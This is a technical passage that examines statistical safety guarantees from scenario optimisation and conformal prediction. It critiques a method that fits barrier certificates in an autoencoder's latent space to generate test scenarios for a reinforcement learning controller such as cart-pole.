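The sum in the theorem resembles the plain binomial limit, with $k+d-1$ in place of $k$, so fitting $d$ parameters weakens the guarantee about as much as $d-1$ extra failures would. The coefficient in front of the sum weakens it further, to account for choosing the discards after seeing the data.

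The proof starts with $k$ samples reserved in advance, and the engineer fits $\phi$ to the other $N-k$. If the result has violation probability $v$, it violates all $k$ reserved samples with probability $v^k$, because the fit didn't use them. Campi and Garatti bound the probability that a particular set of discards leads to a bad solution by combining this with an earlier theorem on the distribution of $v$ when no samples are discarded. But the engineer could have discarded any $k$ of the $N$ samples, so the proof sums the bound over all $\binom{N}{k}$ sets. After cancellation, only $\binom{k+d-1}{k}$ remains in front of the sum.

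In the hardest convex problems, the coefficient $\binom{k+d-1}{k}$ is also the number of different solutions that violate $k$ of the sampled constraints, and the theorem has to hold even if an engineer chooses the worst one. In the threshold example, $d$ is 1 and the coefficient is 1, because the only possible solution is the one left after removing the $k$ largest samples. With 9 parameters and 50 discards, there can be about 1.9 billion solutions.

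Summing over all the sets may make the bound looser than necessary. Campi and Garatti show that no coefficient below 1 works for all problems and discard rules, but the smallest that does is unknown. More restrictive rules can give tighter bounds. Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2022), in *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints*, solve the program repeatedly, each time discarding a batch of $d$ samples that includes all those that determine the solution. Under a further technical condition, the theorem then holds without the coefficient, and they show that this bound cannot be improved. Cannon (2017) selects samples at random and also gets tighter bounds than those for greedy or optimal discarding.

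### Checking the shortened formula

Prashant and Easwaran quote the full theorem and then give a shorter formula, Corollary 6, which they use to calculate their bounds. With $d$ for the number of parameters, it is

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{N}\left(k+d-1+\sqrt{2k\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}+2(d-1)\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\right).$$

The right side should be the smallest $\varepsilon$ that the engineer may claim. The table compares it with other calculations, using $N = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.001$ from the paper's experiments, and 50 failures and 9 parameters as an illustration. A linear certificate on an eight-dimensional latent space has 9 parameters, one weight per dimension plus an offset. The numbers in the table were calculated for this report.

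| Calculation | Smallest $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| Plain binomial limit, with nothing fitted | 0.075 |
| Theorem without its coefficient | 0.084 |
| Corollary 6 | 0.086 |
| Full theorem | 0.127 |
| Explicit formula of Campi and Garatti | 0.197 |

The plain limit is the smallest because it applies to something fixed before the runs. If the engineer only wants to know how often the controller fails, the correct limit is 0.075, whatever certificate she fits afterwards. Fitting 9 parameters raises the limit to 0.084. The coefficient raises it further, to 0.127, because the sum must then be below $0.001$ divided by 1.9 billion, or about $5 \times 10^{-13}$.

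Corollary 6 gives a value about a third below the theorem's. The proof is in the paper's supplementary material, and the main text doesn't explain why the coefficient disappears. Campi and Garatti also give a shortened formula, but theirs keeps a term for the coefficient:

$$k \le \varepsilon N - d + 1 - \sqrt{2\varepsilon N \ln\frac{(\varepsilon N)^{d-1}}{\delta}}.$$

The factor $(\varepsilon N)^{d-1}$ overestimates the coefficient, so this formula is safe but loose, and they recommend solving the original inequality numerically for a more precise answer. Removing the factor lowers the result from 0.197 to 0.094. Also replacing $\varepsilon N$ under the root with the smaller $k+d-1$ lowers it to 0.086 and gives exactly Corollary 6. Removing the factor is unjustified for an arbitrary discard rule, and the replacement under the root is unjustified even with no discards.

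The corollary cannot be correct in general. With one parameter and no failures, it gives $\varepsilon = 0$ for any number of runs, so a single successful run would prove that the controller never fails. With 9 parameters and no failures in 1,000 runs, it gives $\varepsilon = 0.0185$, whereas the theorem gives 0.021. The theorem is exact for the hardest convex problems when there are no discards. In those problems, the violation probability exceeds 0.0185 about 0.5% of the time, five times the stated $\delta$.

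For the case with 50 failures, known results neither prove nor disprove the corollary's 0.086. The worst case is between 0.084 and 0.127. The discard rule of Romao and colleagues would support a value near the bottom of that range, but Prashant and Easwaran use a different rule, discarding the runs that failed. Until someone proves a better bound for their rule, the supported value is 0.127, assuming that the fitting problem meets the theorem's conditions.

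The gap narrows with more runs. With 10,000 runs and 500 failures, the plain limit is 0.057, Corollary 6 gives 0.059 and the theorem gives 0.074. As $N$ grows, the theorem's value approaches the observed failure rate, so the shortcut matters most when there are few runs.

### When the problem is not convex

The theorem depends on the geometric fact that, in a convex problem with $d$ parameters, at most $d$ of the sampled constraints would each change the solution if removed on its own. In a non-convex problem, this can be true of every sampled constraint, however few parameters there are, so the parameter count doesn't limit how closely the solution depends on the sample. Fitting a neural network is usually a non-convex problem.

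Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018), in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, count this dependence after solving the problem. They look for a small subset of the samples from which the same procedure would have produced the same solution. Let $s$ be its size. One version of their bound is

$$\varepsilon(s) = 1-\left(\frac{\delta}{N\binom{N}{s}}\right)^{1/(N-s)} \quad\text{for } s < N, \qquad \varepsilon(N) = 1.$$

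The proof resembles the zero-failure calculation. If $s$ particular samples determine the solution, the other $N-s$ act as new tests of it. A solution with violation probability above $\varepsilon$ passes all of them with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{N-s}$. The engineer didn't know in advance which samples would matter, or how many, so the proof adds up these probabilities over subsets of every size, which introduces the factors $\binom{N}{s}$ and $N$.

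To find a small subset, an engineer can remove one sample, solve again, and leave that sample out if the solution stays the same. Checking every sample this way means solving the problem $N$ more times, which takes a lot of computation for a neural network. The subset doesn't have to be the smallest possible, but a larger one gives a weaker bound. The solution doesn't have to be the best one either, as long as the procedure always returns the same solution for the same samples. An engineer whose training uses random numbers would need to use the same ones in every run.

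Campi and colleagues test the method on a control problem with eight inputs, each restricted to whole numbers from −5 to 5, using 1,000 random versions of the system as samples. An earlier theory guaranteed only that at most 511 samples determine the solution, which is too many for a useful bound. The search found a subset of three that was enough, which gave a violation probability of at most 0.039 with $\delta = 10^{-6}$. When they repeated the experiment 100 times with new samples, the subset always had between three and seven members, and the claimed bound was correct every time.

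This more general bound is looser. With 1,000 samples and $\delta = 0.001$, it is 0.062 for a solution that depends on nine samples, compared with 0.021 for a convex problem with nine parameters and no discards. The engineer also can't calculate in advance how many samples she needs, because $s$ is unknown until she has solved the problem. Campi and colleagues leave discarding to later work, so the solution must satisfy every sampled constraint. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover a non-convex certificate fitted after throwing out 50 failed runs.

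### The link to conformal prediction

The engineer can avoid all of these difficulties by keeping some runs out of the fitting. Machine learning researchers do this in split conformal prediction, a method for attaching error rates to a model's predictions. They freeze the model, score each held-out case, and use the scores to set a threshold.

For a controller, the score could measure how close a run came to failure, with 0 or more meaning that it failed. Suppose $k$ of $N$ held-out runs fail. A new run's score is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ places in the ranking, and it must be among the $k+1$ highest if the run fails, so the probability of failure is at most $(k+1)/(N+1)$. For 50 failures in 1,000 runs, this bound is 0.051. The bound holds on average over all possible held-out sets, but an unlucky set could make the controller look better than it is. A bound that holds with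 99.9% confidence for the set actually drawn must be larger.

Lin and Bansal (2023) show in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* that this larger number is the plain binomial limit, here 0.075. Setting the conformal threshold amounts to solving a sampled program with one variable. The goal is to find the smallest threshold that a new score exceeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and the engineer discards the $k$ highest scores. This is Campi and Garatti's threshold example again, with $d = 1$, so the coefficient is 1, the sum stops at $k$, and the theorem becomes the plain limit. Lin and Bansal also prove that any split conformal problem reduces to a sampled program in this way, and they believe they were the first to prove a strong connection between the two fields.

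They choose the error rate in their conformal argument after counting the failures, but the standard theorem requires a rate fixed beforehand. The limit is still valid because the binomial argument proves it directly for any set fixed in advance.

They apply it to three simulated cars that must avoid colliding. A neural network estimates which starting states are safe, and they simulate runs from random states in the estimated safe region. Their earlier method could certify only a region in which no sampled run failed. Allowing some failures let them expand the certified region from 56% to 81% of the state space, while the guaranteed safe fraction of the region fell only from 99.999% to 99.974%. They used $\delta = 10^{-16}$, so even comparing thousands of candidate regions would barely reduce confidence in the guarantee.

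The same approach works for a barrier certificate. Cannon proves a related result for solving a sampled program and then counting violations on additional samples. With 1,000 runs, the engineer could fit the certificate on 500 and test it on the other 500. If 25 of the test runs violate its constraint, the plain limit is 0.088, well below the 0.127 from fitting and judging on all 1,000. The plain limit holds for any number of parameters and any method of fitting, convex or not. However, she has only half as many runs to fit the certificate, so its border may be less accurate.

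## Two barrier certificates in the latent space of an autoencoder

Testing on held-out runs gives a sound limit on how often the controller fails, but it doesn't identify which states are dangerous. To find them, Prashant and Easwaran fit two barrier certificates to the VAE's codes instead of the states themselves, which keeps the certificates small. Their controller sees images, and a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. A linear certificate on such images would have 12,289 parameters, while one on an eight-dimensional latent space has only 9. The scenario theorem gives no bound unless there are more runs than parameters.

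### From pixels to codes

Training has two phases. In the first, the controller learns from images for 100,000 episodes (runs) with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After each episode, a batch update trains the VAE to reconstruct the images the controller encountered, with a weight of 0.6 on the divergence term. Because the VAE trains alongside the controller, its data include the early controller's many falls. The finished controller's runs alone would have contained few failures.

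The certificates require a trained controller, a trained encoder and $N$ runs of the controller, with $N$ set to 1,000 in the experiments. If the engineer records these runs after training the VAE, the VAE's many weights don't count as fitted parameters in the theorem.

The encoder turns a run $\tau = (s_0, s_1, \dots)$ into an encoded run $\zeta = (z_0, z_1, \dots)$ by drawing one code for each state, $z_i \sim Q_\theta(z \mid s_i)$. Because the draw is random, a state near a certificate's border can have a code inside the region on one draw and outside it on the next.

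### Two half-spaces and a gap

Both certificates are linear functions of the code:

$$B_1(z) = w_1 \cdot z + b_1, \qquad B_2(z) = w_2 \cdot z + b_2.$$

In a two-dimensional latent space, the border $B = 0$ is a straight line, and the region $B \ge 0$ is everything on one side of it. In more dimensions, the border is a flat surface and the region is a half-space. The inner certificate, $B_1$, gives a strict estimate of the safe region, and the outer certificate, $B_2$, gives a looser one. The gap region consists of the codes with $B_2(z) \ge 0$ and $B_1(z) < 0$. Prashant and Easwaran call these states "tentatively unsafe" and want to train the controller on them.

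The method assumes that every starting state lies inside both regions. It also assumes that the inner region lies inside the outer one whenever $\varepsilon_1 < \varepsilon_2$, where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the violation probabilities that the two certificates tolerate.

The first assumption is awkward for cart-pole. Every run starts within about 3° of upright, so every recorded failure began in a state that the inner region has to include. Prashant and Easwaran suggest that an engineer can remove an unsafe starting state from the distribution, but that changes the distribution of runs, so she would need new runs for the bound.

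### The two programs

The inner certificate should satisfy

$$\mathbb{P}\big(B_1(z) > 0 \,\big|\, \mathbb{P}(U(\tau) < 0) > \varepsilon_1\big) < \delta \quad \text{for all } z \in \zeta.$$

In words, if runs through a code fail more often than $\varepsilon_1$, that code should have a probability below $\delta$ of lying in the inner region. To find such a certificate, Prashant and Easwaran write the chance-constrained program

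$$\max_{w_1, b_1}\; \min_{z,\, z'}\; B_1(z') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}(U(\tau) < 0) < \varepsilon_1.$$

Here $z$ is a code inside the inner region and $z'$ is the next code on the same run. The minimum selects the next code with the lowest certificate value, which is the one closest to leaving the region or furthest outside it. Maximising that value pulls the code back into the region. The objective therefore promotes the step condition of a barrier certificate, which requires a run inside the region to stay inside.

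The outer program reverses everything:

$$\min_{w_2, b_2}\; \max_{z,\, z'}\; B_2(z') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}(U(\tau) < 0) > \varepsilon_2.$$

In the sampled versions, the constraint becomes $U(\tau_i) > 0$ for every run $i$ in the inner program and $U(\tau_i) < 0$ for every run $i$ in the outer one. Both programs use the same $N$ runs. The inner program may discard the $k_1$ runs that break its constraint, and the outer program may discard the $k_2$ runs that break its own. Corollary 6, the shortened formula from the theorem, then converts $k_1$ into $\varepsilon_1$ and $k_2$ into $\varepsilon_2$.

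Prashant and Easwaran call the programs primal and dual, by which they mean that the inner region grows outward from the starting states while the outer region shrinks inward from the whole latent space. Unlike a normal dual program in optimisation, theirs does not have one variable for each constraint of the primal.

### Algorithm 1

The published algorithm fits the inner certificate first:

1. Line 1 sets the initial regions. The inner region is the set of codes of the starting states, and the outer region is approximately the whole latent space.
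2. Lines 2 and 3 identify the $k_1$ runs that violate the constraint and collect all the states from the other $N - k_1$ runs.
3. Line 4 opens a loop. The algorithm draws a code for each collected state, keeps the codes with $B_1 \ge 0$, and adds them to a stored list of codes in the region.
4. For each state it kept, it looks up the states that came next in the retained runs, encodes them, and selects the code with the highest value of $B_1$.
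5. From these selected codes it takes the highest of all, $z^{\max}$.
6. It then changes the parameters to raise $B_1$ at that code. For a linear function, this means adding $\alpha z^{\max}$ to $w_1$ and $\alpha$ to $b_1$. The step size $\alpha$ is 0.01 in the experiments.
7. Line 15 ends the loop when $B_1$ converges.

Lines 16 to 18 find the $k_2$ runs that violate the outer program's constraint and repeat the loop for $B_2$, this time shrinking the region. Prashant and Easwaran give the exact construction of the outer certificate in their supplementary material.

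The checks below are based on this report's own reading of the published formulas. The supplementary material was not available and may settle some of these checks.

### Whether the regions are nested

One half-space can lie inside another only if their borders are parallel. If the borders cross, part of each half-space lies outside the other. Algorithm 1 fits $w_1$ and $w_2$ in separate loops, so nothing keeps the borders parallel. Prashant and Easwaran consider the assumption realistic because they build both certificates from the same runs, but two different lines fitted to the same data usually cross.

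The boundaries of the two regions may cross too far from the origin to matter. For example, let $B_1(z) = z_1$ and $B_2(z) = z_1 + 0.1 z_2 + 1$ in a two-dimensional latent space. The code $(0, -20)$ is in the inner region but outside the outer region, because $B_2$ is $-1$ there. But all such codes have $z_2$ below $-10$, and the VAE's training keeps most codes within a few units of 0, so the regions are nested where most codes occur.

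An engineer can check whether the two regions are nested within a chosen box of codes by solving a small linear program, which finds the lowest value of $B_2$ among codes in the box that satisfy $B_1 \ge 0$. If that value is at least 0, the regions are nested throughout the box. She can also guarantee nesting by using the same direction $w$ for both certificates and fitting only two offsets, $b_1 \le b_2$. For an eight-dimensional latent space, this reduces the number of parameters from 18 to 10. The supplement might show that the two certificates already share a direction, or that the method considers only a bounded set of codes.

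Nesting affects which states the controller practises on. Prashant and Easwaran's (2026) three-page summary for the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, defines the gap as the symmetric difference of the regions, which is the set of codes in exactly one of them. For nested regions, this matches the gap defined above. If the borders cross, it also includes codes that the strict certificate accepts and the generous one rejects, and it is hard to say what those codes have in common.

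### A pole that falls both ways

A linear certificate has only one border, so it can mark off danger on only one side, but a pole can fall to the left or to the right. Suppose the code of an upright pole lies halfway between the codes of a pole fallen to the left and one fallen to the right. Since $B$ is linear, its value for the upright pole is the average of its values for the two fallen poles. If $B$ is negative for both fallen poles, it is also negative for the upright pole, where every run starts.

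More generally, a linear certificate can separate the starting codes from the failures exactly when the smallest convex shapes around the two sets don't touch. This can happen even for cart-pole, because the encoder is a neural network and may bend the states so that both kinds of fall end up on the same side of the latent space. But that would be luck, since VAE training doesn't account for safety and a pole leaning left doesn't look like one leaning right.

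The same difficulty appears in the method's predecessor, *PAS*, where Singh and Easwaran fit a linear certificate directly to physical states. In their version of cart-pole, the cart is unsafe if its position is below −1 or above 1. The certificate has two parameters, a weight and an offset for the position, so its region is everything on one side of a point and cannot exclude both unsafe zones. Singh and Easwaran instead plot the region as a segment between the lowest and highest positions stored during fitting. The ends of that segment depend on where the recorded runs went, and the certificate can account for at most one end.

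For a well-trained controller, the segment nearly matches the safe zone. One end lies at the edge of an unsafe zone, and the other extends slightly into the opposite unsafe zone. For a badly trained controller, the segment covers the whole range of positions, including both unsafe zones. Some overlap is expected, because *PAS* gives each step in an unsafe zone a cost and accepts runs whose total cost stays under a threshold.

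The simplest repair is a certificate that is curved in $z$ but still linear in its parameters, such as a quadratic polynomial. Xue and colleagues use quadratic templates in most of their examples, and a quadratic region can be an ellipse that excludes danger on every side. However, on an eight-dimensional latent space, a quadratic certificate has 45 parameters instead of 9. With 1,000 runs, $\delta = 0.001$ and no discards, this raises the theorem's limit on the violation probability from 0.021 to about 0.068. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) also restricts barrier functions to those linear in their parameters, so that scenario optimisation can reduce the number of samples compared with an analysis that covers more general barrier functions.

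Two linear certificates, one for each direction of fall, would need only 18 parameters. The safe region would be the strip where both are nonnegative. The engineer could also train the encoder to predict $U$ from the code through a linear layer, which would encourage a latent space with all failures on one side. The supplement could report how well a linear border separates failed from safe runs in the latent space.

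### The failure count and the certificate

The printed constraint, $U(\tau_i) > 0$, doesn't contain $w_1$ or $b_1$, so the choice of certificate can't affect whether run $i$ satisfies it. The run satisfies it exactly when the pole stays up, which depends only on the controller and the environment. The number of discarded runs $k_1$ is therefore fixed before the fitting begins, and so is $\varepsilon_1$ for a given number of parameters.

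Suppose the engineer fits the inner certificate and then changes $b_1$. Whether she raises it until the certificate's region covers every code the encoder has ever produced or lowers it until the region contains almost nothing, $\varepsilon_1$ stays the same. $\varepsilon_1$ bounds how often the controller fails when runs start from the usual distribution. It contains no information about the region, and in particular it doesn't bound the failure rate of runs that start elsewhere in the region.

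This bound is useful, though the plain binomial limit gives a tighter one from the same failure count. *SPoRt*, a method for certified training without a model of the environment, also uses scenario theory to bound how often a base controller violates a safety property. It then bounds the violation probability of a new controller using a ratio that compares the two controllers. A certificate is still worth fitting because it can add the location of the danger, which someone generating test scenarios needs, but the statistical guarantee does not cover that location.

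Singh and Easwaran's original constraint does contain the certificate. It requires the cost of a run, summed over only the states inside the region, to stay below the threshold. Moving the region's border changes which states count, so a region that excludes the dangerous part of a run can satisfy the constraint. But in practice, their algorithm removes the violating runs before it fits anything, and they note that the number of violations is fixed for a given threshold and number of runs. The count they put into the formula therefore doesn't depend on the certificate either.

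The theorem also requires a convex constraint, and theirs isn't convex in general. Suppose a run passes through two costly states, and the threshold allows one of them inside the region. A certificate that excludes either state is acceptable, but one halfway between two acceptable certificates can include both states and break the constraint. If the threshold allows no cost inside the region, the certificate must exclude every costly state, and this problem doesn't arise.

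Two other sampled certificates do this properly. Akella and Ames include their ratio $\gamma$ in every sampled constraint and prove that the program always has exactly one solution. They define a violation as a transition in which the safety margin shrinks faster than $\gamma$ allows. Xue and colleagues include the certificate's coefficients in their sampled constraints, along with a slack that they minimise.

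A constraint for the latent space would similarly have to relate a run's codes to its outcome. The kind of guarantee also matters, because an engineer who chooses test states after seeing the certificate needs a guarantee that holds for all states at once. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees* distinguishes this from a guarantee for any one fixed state, and obtains the all-states guarantee for its linear class.

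### What the two bounds measure

The theorem gives only upper limits on the violation probability, whichever program supplied the count, although Prashant and Easwaran describe $\varepsilon_1$ as a lower bound and $\varepsilon_2$ as an upper bound. Corollary 6 restricts only what the engineer may claim, although its form, $\varepsilon \ge \dots$, can suggest a lower limit on how often the controller fails.

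With more than one parameter, the $\varepsilon_1$ from Corollary 6 is also too large to be a lower confidence limit, because it is always above the observed failure rate and a lower limit has to be below it. In the earlier example of 50 failures in 1,000 runs, the lower binomial limit is 0.031 and the upper one is 0.075, while Corollary 6 gives 0.086.

The second program does contain a lower limit, though not where Prashant and Easwaran place it. Its constraint is $U(\tau_i) < 0$, which only the safe runs violate, so $k_2$ counts safe runs. The theorem then says that the probability of a safe run is at most $\varepsilon_2$, so the controller fails with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon_2$. Under this reading, the inner program gives the upper limit on the failure probability and the outer program gives the lower one.

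The published results fit neither this reading nor the printed algorithm. Every run is either safe or unsafe, so it counts towards exactly one of $k_1$ and $k_2$, and $k_1 + k_2 = N$. By Corollary 6, each $\varepsilon_i$ is at least $k_i/N$, so $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ must be at least 1. However, the reported pairs sum to between 0.25 and 0.71.

For cart-pole after the first training phase, the reported $\varepsilon_1$ is 0.21 and the reported $\varepsilon_2$ is 0.48. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.001$, an $\varepsilon_1$ of 0.21 corresponds to at most about 163 failed runs. That leaves at least 837 safe runs, for which the corollary gives an $\varepsilon_2$ of about 0.94. The reported 0.48 corresponds to a $k_2$ of at most about 405, so more than 400 of the 1,000 runs appear in neither count. These figures are approximate because the reported values are averages over several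 training runs. Prashant and Easwaran must have counted $k_2$ in some other way, and the supplement's construction of the outer certificate is the most likely place to find out how.

The fix depends on what the two numbers are for. If they are meant to enclose the controller's failure rate, the two binomial limits do that without a certificate. In the example above, the engineer could claim a rate between 0.031 and 0.075 with 99.8% confidence, since each limit has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If they are meant to describe how safe each region is, which is closer to the second assumption, she has to start runs from states drawn from each region and count the failures separately. Both results would then correctly be upper limits. For this she needs a simulator she can set to any state, and she must fix the regions before the new runs.

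In either case, Prashant and Easwaran's use of $|\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2|$ as the tightness of the guarantee needs care. The difference measures uncertainty if the two values are a lower and an upper limit on the same quantity, but not if both are upper limits.

### Signs, extremes and scale

The condition that defines the outer certificate, Equation 2 in the paper, is

$$\mathbb{P}\big(B_2(z) > 0 \,\big|\, \mathbb{P}(U(\tau) < 0) < \varepsilon_2\big) < \delta \quad \text{for all } z \in \zeta.$$

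This means that codes from which the controller rarely fails have a probability below $\delta$ of lying in the outer region. A generous estimate of the safe region should contain those codes, so the condition seems to be reversed. The AAMAS summary by Prashant and Easwaran repeats the condition.

There are two ways to correct it. Replacing $B_2(z) > 0$ with $B_2(z) < 0$ gives a region that rarely leaves out a code with a violation probability below $\varepsilon_2$. Apart from rare errors, the inner region contains only codes with violation probabilities up to $\varepsilon_1$, so if $\varepsilon_1 < \varepsilon_2$, the definitions imply that the outer region contains nearly all of the inner one. Reversing the inequality before $\varepsilon_2$ instead gives a second strict certificate with a looser tolerance. The first correction fits the description of the outer region as generous, while the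 second fits the description of $\varepsilon_2$ as the amount of unsafe behaviour that region tolerates. Lines 2 and 16 of Algorithm 1 seem to have a similar error. As written, line 2 searches for runs that violate $U(\tau) < 0$, which are the safe ones, but the inner program has to discard the unsafe ones.

A more serious mismatch is that the inner program raises the lowest next value of $B_1$, while Algorithm 1 raises the highest. Suppose two of the next codes are $(2, 0)$, with $B_1 = 0.8$, and $(-2, 0)$, with $B_1 = -0.3$. The second code has left the region, so the program would raise $B_1$ there. The algorithm instead selects the first code, which is already well inside, and adds $0.01 \times (2, 0)$ to $w_1$ and 0.01 to $b_1$. This raises $B_1$ by 0.05 at the first code and lowers it by 0.03 at the second, which is now further outside the region.

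If the same code $z^*$ is the highest on every pass, the updates eventually outweigh the initial parameters, and the region approaches $z^* \cdot z \ge -1$. For $z^* = (2, 0)$, this region is $z_1 \ge -0.5$. The final border would then depend on one extreme code and not on where the controller fails.

The algorithm in *PAS* suggests how this happened. It maximises $-B(s')$, which selects the lowest next value, and considers only next states with $B(s') \le 0$, so it has nothing new to correct once every next state is inside. The 2026 version appears to have lost both the minus sign and this condition. Restoring them would make the algorithm match the program again, and the code used in the experiments may well include them.

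Restoring the sign still leaves the scale of $w$ and $b$ undetermined. Doubling both parameters doubles every value of $B$ without moving the border. The inner program's objective is therefore unbounded, so it has no optimal solution, although the theorem requires exactly one. The outer program has the opposite problem, because halving the parameters halves any positive maximum. In the algorithm, $b_1$ rises by 0.01 on every pass, so the values of $B_1$ never converge, even if the border does.

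Limiting the parameters isn't enough by itself, because neither program requires the certificate to be negative anywhere. The constant function $B = 1$ includes every starting state, and no run leaves its region, but it classifies every state as safe. Algorithm 1 discards the failed runs before fitting the inner certificate, so the fit uses none of the states in which the controller failed. Xue and colleagues avoid both problems by limiting the size of each coefficient, to 10 in their experiments, and requiring $B$ to be at most −0.001 on every unsafe state. Their objective maximizes the average of $B$ over the starting states, and the requirement on unsafe states keeps the region from covering every state.

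### A program that would avoid most of these problems

An engineer could carry these repairs over to the latent space with a standard method for separating two groups of points. She looks for the flat border with the widest empty margin on both sides:

$$\max_{w,\, b,\, m}\; m \quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{cases}
w \cdot z + b \ge m & \text{for every code on a safe run,}\\
w \cdot z + b \le -m & \text{for the code at which a run fails,}\\
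\lVert w \rVert \le 1, \quad |b| \le b_{\max}.
\end{cases}$$

Each run supplies one constraint on the parameters, or a group of constraints that counts as one. The program is convex and has a fixed scale, so with a rule for breaking ties, scenario optimisation would bound the probability that a new run doesn't fit the border, either because it is safe but comes too close or because it fails on the wrong side. The inner region could be $w \cdot z + b \ge m$ and the outer region $w \cdot z + b \ge -m$. Their borders are parallel, so the regions are nested. In the fitted data, the gap between the borders contains no code from a safe run and no failure, only codes that failed runs passed through before failing and codes that the controller never produced.

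This bound would still apply only to runs from the usual starting states, and the border would still be flat. If the largest possible $m$ is 0, the program has found no flat border with a margin between the safe codes and the failures. This is likely for cart-pole, because the pole can fall in two directions. The engineer would then have to discard more runs, use a curved certificate or retrain the encoder.

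## From a region of latent space to a test the controller can run

A point in the gap between the two certificates is a short list of numbers, and a controller cannot start from that. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni et al., 2025) defines a test case as a complete simulator state plus a key that fixes all the random numbers the simulator will draw. The VAE's decoder turns the point into an image, which contains neither the complete state nor the key. Someone still has to find a simulator state that fits the image, or a recorded run that passed through something like it.

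### A gap in two dimensions

Suppose the latent space has two dimensions and the certificates are

$$B_1(z) = 1 - z_1, \qquad B_2(z) = 2 - z_1.$$

The inner region is $z_1 \le 1$ and the outer region is $z_1 \le 2$, so the gap contains every code with $z_1$ between 1 and 2, whatever its $z_2$. Under the standard normal prior, a random code lies in the gap with probability $0.977 - 0.841 = 0.136$. If an engineer draws 1,000 codes, about 136 will be in the gap. Half of those will have $z_1$ below 1.34, because the prior density decreases away from 0, so her tests would cluster near the inner border. To spread them evenly, she could draw $z_1$ uniformly between 1 and 2.

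Suppose she picks the code $(1.30, 0.40)$. She then adds neighbours, which are codes less than a distance $\beta$ away. Prashant and Easwaran use $\beta = 0.05$, so $(1.33, 0.43)$ is a neighbour, at a distance of 0.042. She decodes each code into an image.

The two images will probably be almost identical, because the decoder learns to return the same state from anywhere in that state's cloud of codes. If the cloud has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each dimension, 88% of the codes for a single state lie more than 0.05 from its centre. A neighbour within 0.05 is then well inside the encoder's noise and adds little.

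The gap contains 13.6% of the prior, but it may contain a quite different share of the controller's recorded states. The prior can also include areas where no recorded state is encoded. The decoder was not trained on those areas, so its output there may not resemble any state.

### Algorithm 2, line by line

Prashant and Easwaran avoid those empty areas by starting from recorded states. Their Algorithm 2 works as follows:

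1. Line 1 encodes the $N$ recorded runs.
2. Line 2 keeps the codes that lie in the gap.
3. Line 3 creates an empty set of starting states.
4. Line 4 opens a loop over the codes from line 2.
5. Line 5 adds the neighbours within $\beta$ of each code.
6. Line 6 decodes the code and its neighbours into states.
7. Line 7 finds the recorded runs that contain one of the decoded states and adds the starting states of those runs to the set.
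8. Line 8 closes the loop.

Training then continues from starting states drawn uniformly from this set.

The neighbours in line 5 form a continuous ball with infinitely many codes, so an implementation has to sample them, and the algorithm doesn't specify how many to take. The accompanying text also describes the neighbours as close to states "known to be unsafe", but the loop runs over gap codes, which are only tentatively unsafe.

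### Looking up old starts or placing the agent

Prashant and Easwaran note that safely generating what happens after a decoded state requires either the dynamics or an encoding that keeps successive states close together. They therefore let the environment produce the run and propose two ways to start it. The first is the lookup in line 7. In the second, an expert with a configurable simulator places the agent directly in the decoded state.

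The lookup selects from the starting states that the engineer already has, which in cart-pole are all within about 3° of upright. It changes how often each one is used but never starts the agent in a new state. If 200 of 1,000 runs passed through the gap, training now uses the starting states of those 200 runs. The agent may still not return to the gap, because its actions may be random and retraining changes them. Prashant and Easwaran say their method generates states outside the distribution seen in training, but as the method is printed, a run can begin in such a state only if the agent is placed there.

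Line 7 also requires a decoded state to belong to a recorded run. A decoded image consists of thousands of generated pixel values, so it will practically never equal a recorded image. If line 7 is taken literally, the set stays empty. The experiments must have used some tolerance or a nearest match, but the main text gives neither. Depending on the size of the tolerance, anywhere from almost none of the runs to all of them could match.

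If the engineer matches each neighbour to the nearest recorded code, she may not need the decoder. Each neighbour lies within 0.05 of the recorded code it came from, so the nearest match will often be that same code. She could get nearly the same set of starts by listing the runs that entered the gap.

The lookup has the advantage of returning only real starts. Placing the agent can produce new tests, but the engineer has to make sure they are valid. Deciding what state to set is the hard part, while setting it in software is fairly easy. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing reinforcement learning policies, can set the initial state of a Gymnasium environment and needs access only to the environment's reset and step functions.

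*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* offers a compromise. Tappler and colleagues replay the first part of a recorded run, action by action, and then hand control to the agent under test. They use longer and longer parts to cover states from near the start to near the goal. An engineer could replay a run until it enters the gap and let the controller take over there, although the starting state wouldn't be new. If she also fixes the simulator's random numbers, the controller starts from exactly the recorded state, with the right velocities.

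### Whether neighbouring codes are equally dangerous

The certificates are useful only if states with similar codes are similarly dangerous, but VAE training only makes those states look similar. Suppose an obstacle in the road covers 4 by 4 pixels of a vehicle's 64 by 64 camera image, or 0.4% of it. A VAE that leaves out the obstacle loses little reconstruction accuracy, so the road with the obstacle and the empty road can have nearly the same code.

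Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show how badly this can go with a system of two variables. The encoder keeps $x_1$ and drops $x_2$, and the system is safe while

$$h = 1 - x_1 - \ell x_2 \ge 0$$

for some constant $\ell > 0$. In their example $x_1$ stays at 0, while $x_2$ grows exponentially from any positive start. If $\ell = 1$ and $x_2$ grows at a rate of 1 per second, a run that starts at $x_2 = 0$ is safe forever, but one that starts at $x_2 = 0.01$ becomes unsafe after 4.6 seconds. The code is 0 throughout both runs. No certificate on the code can guarantee safety here, and no monitor that sees only codes and actions can tell the runs apart.

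Mootz and colleagues use the fiber defect to measure this problem. A code's fiber is the set of states that share that code. The defect is the largest drop in $h$ from a chosen reference state on the fiber to any other reachable state on it. In the example, the defect is infinite. In tests with learned encoders for cart-pole, the defect indicated which encoders could support a meaningful safety bound, but the latent model's prediction error did not. An encoder whose codes are easy to predict may therefore still be unsuitable.

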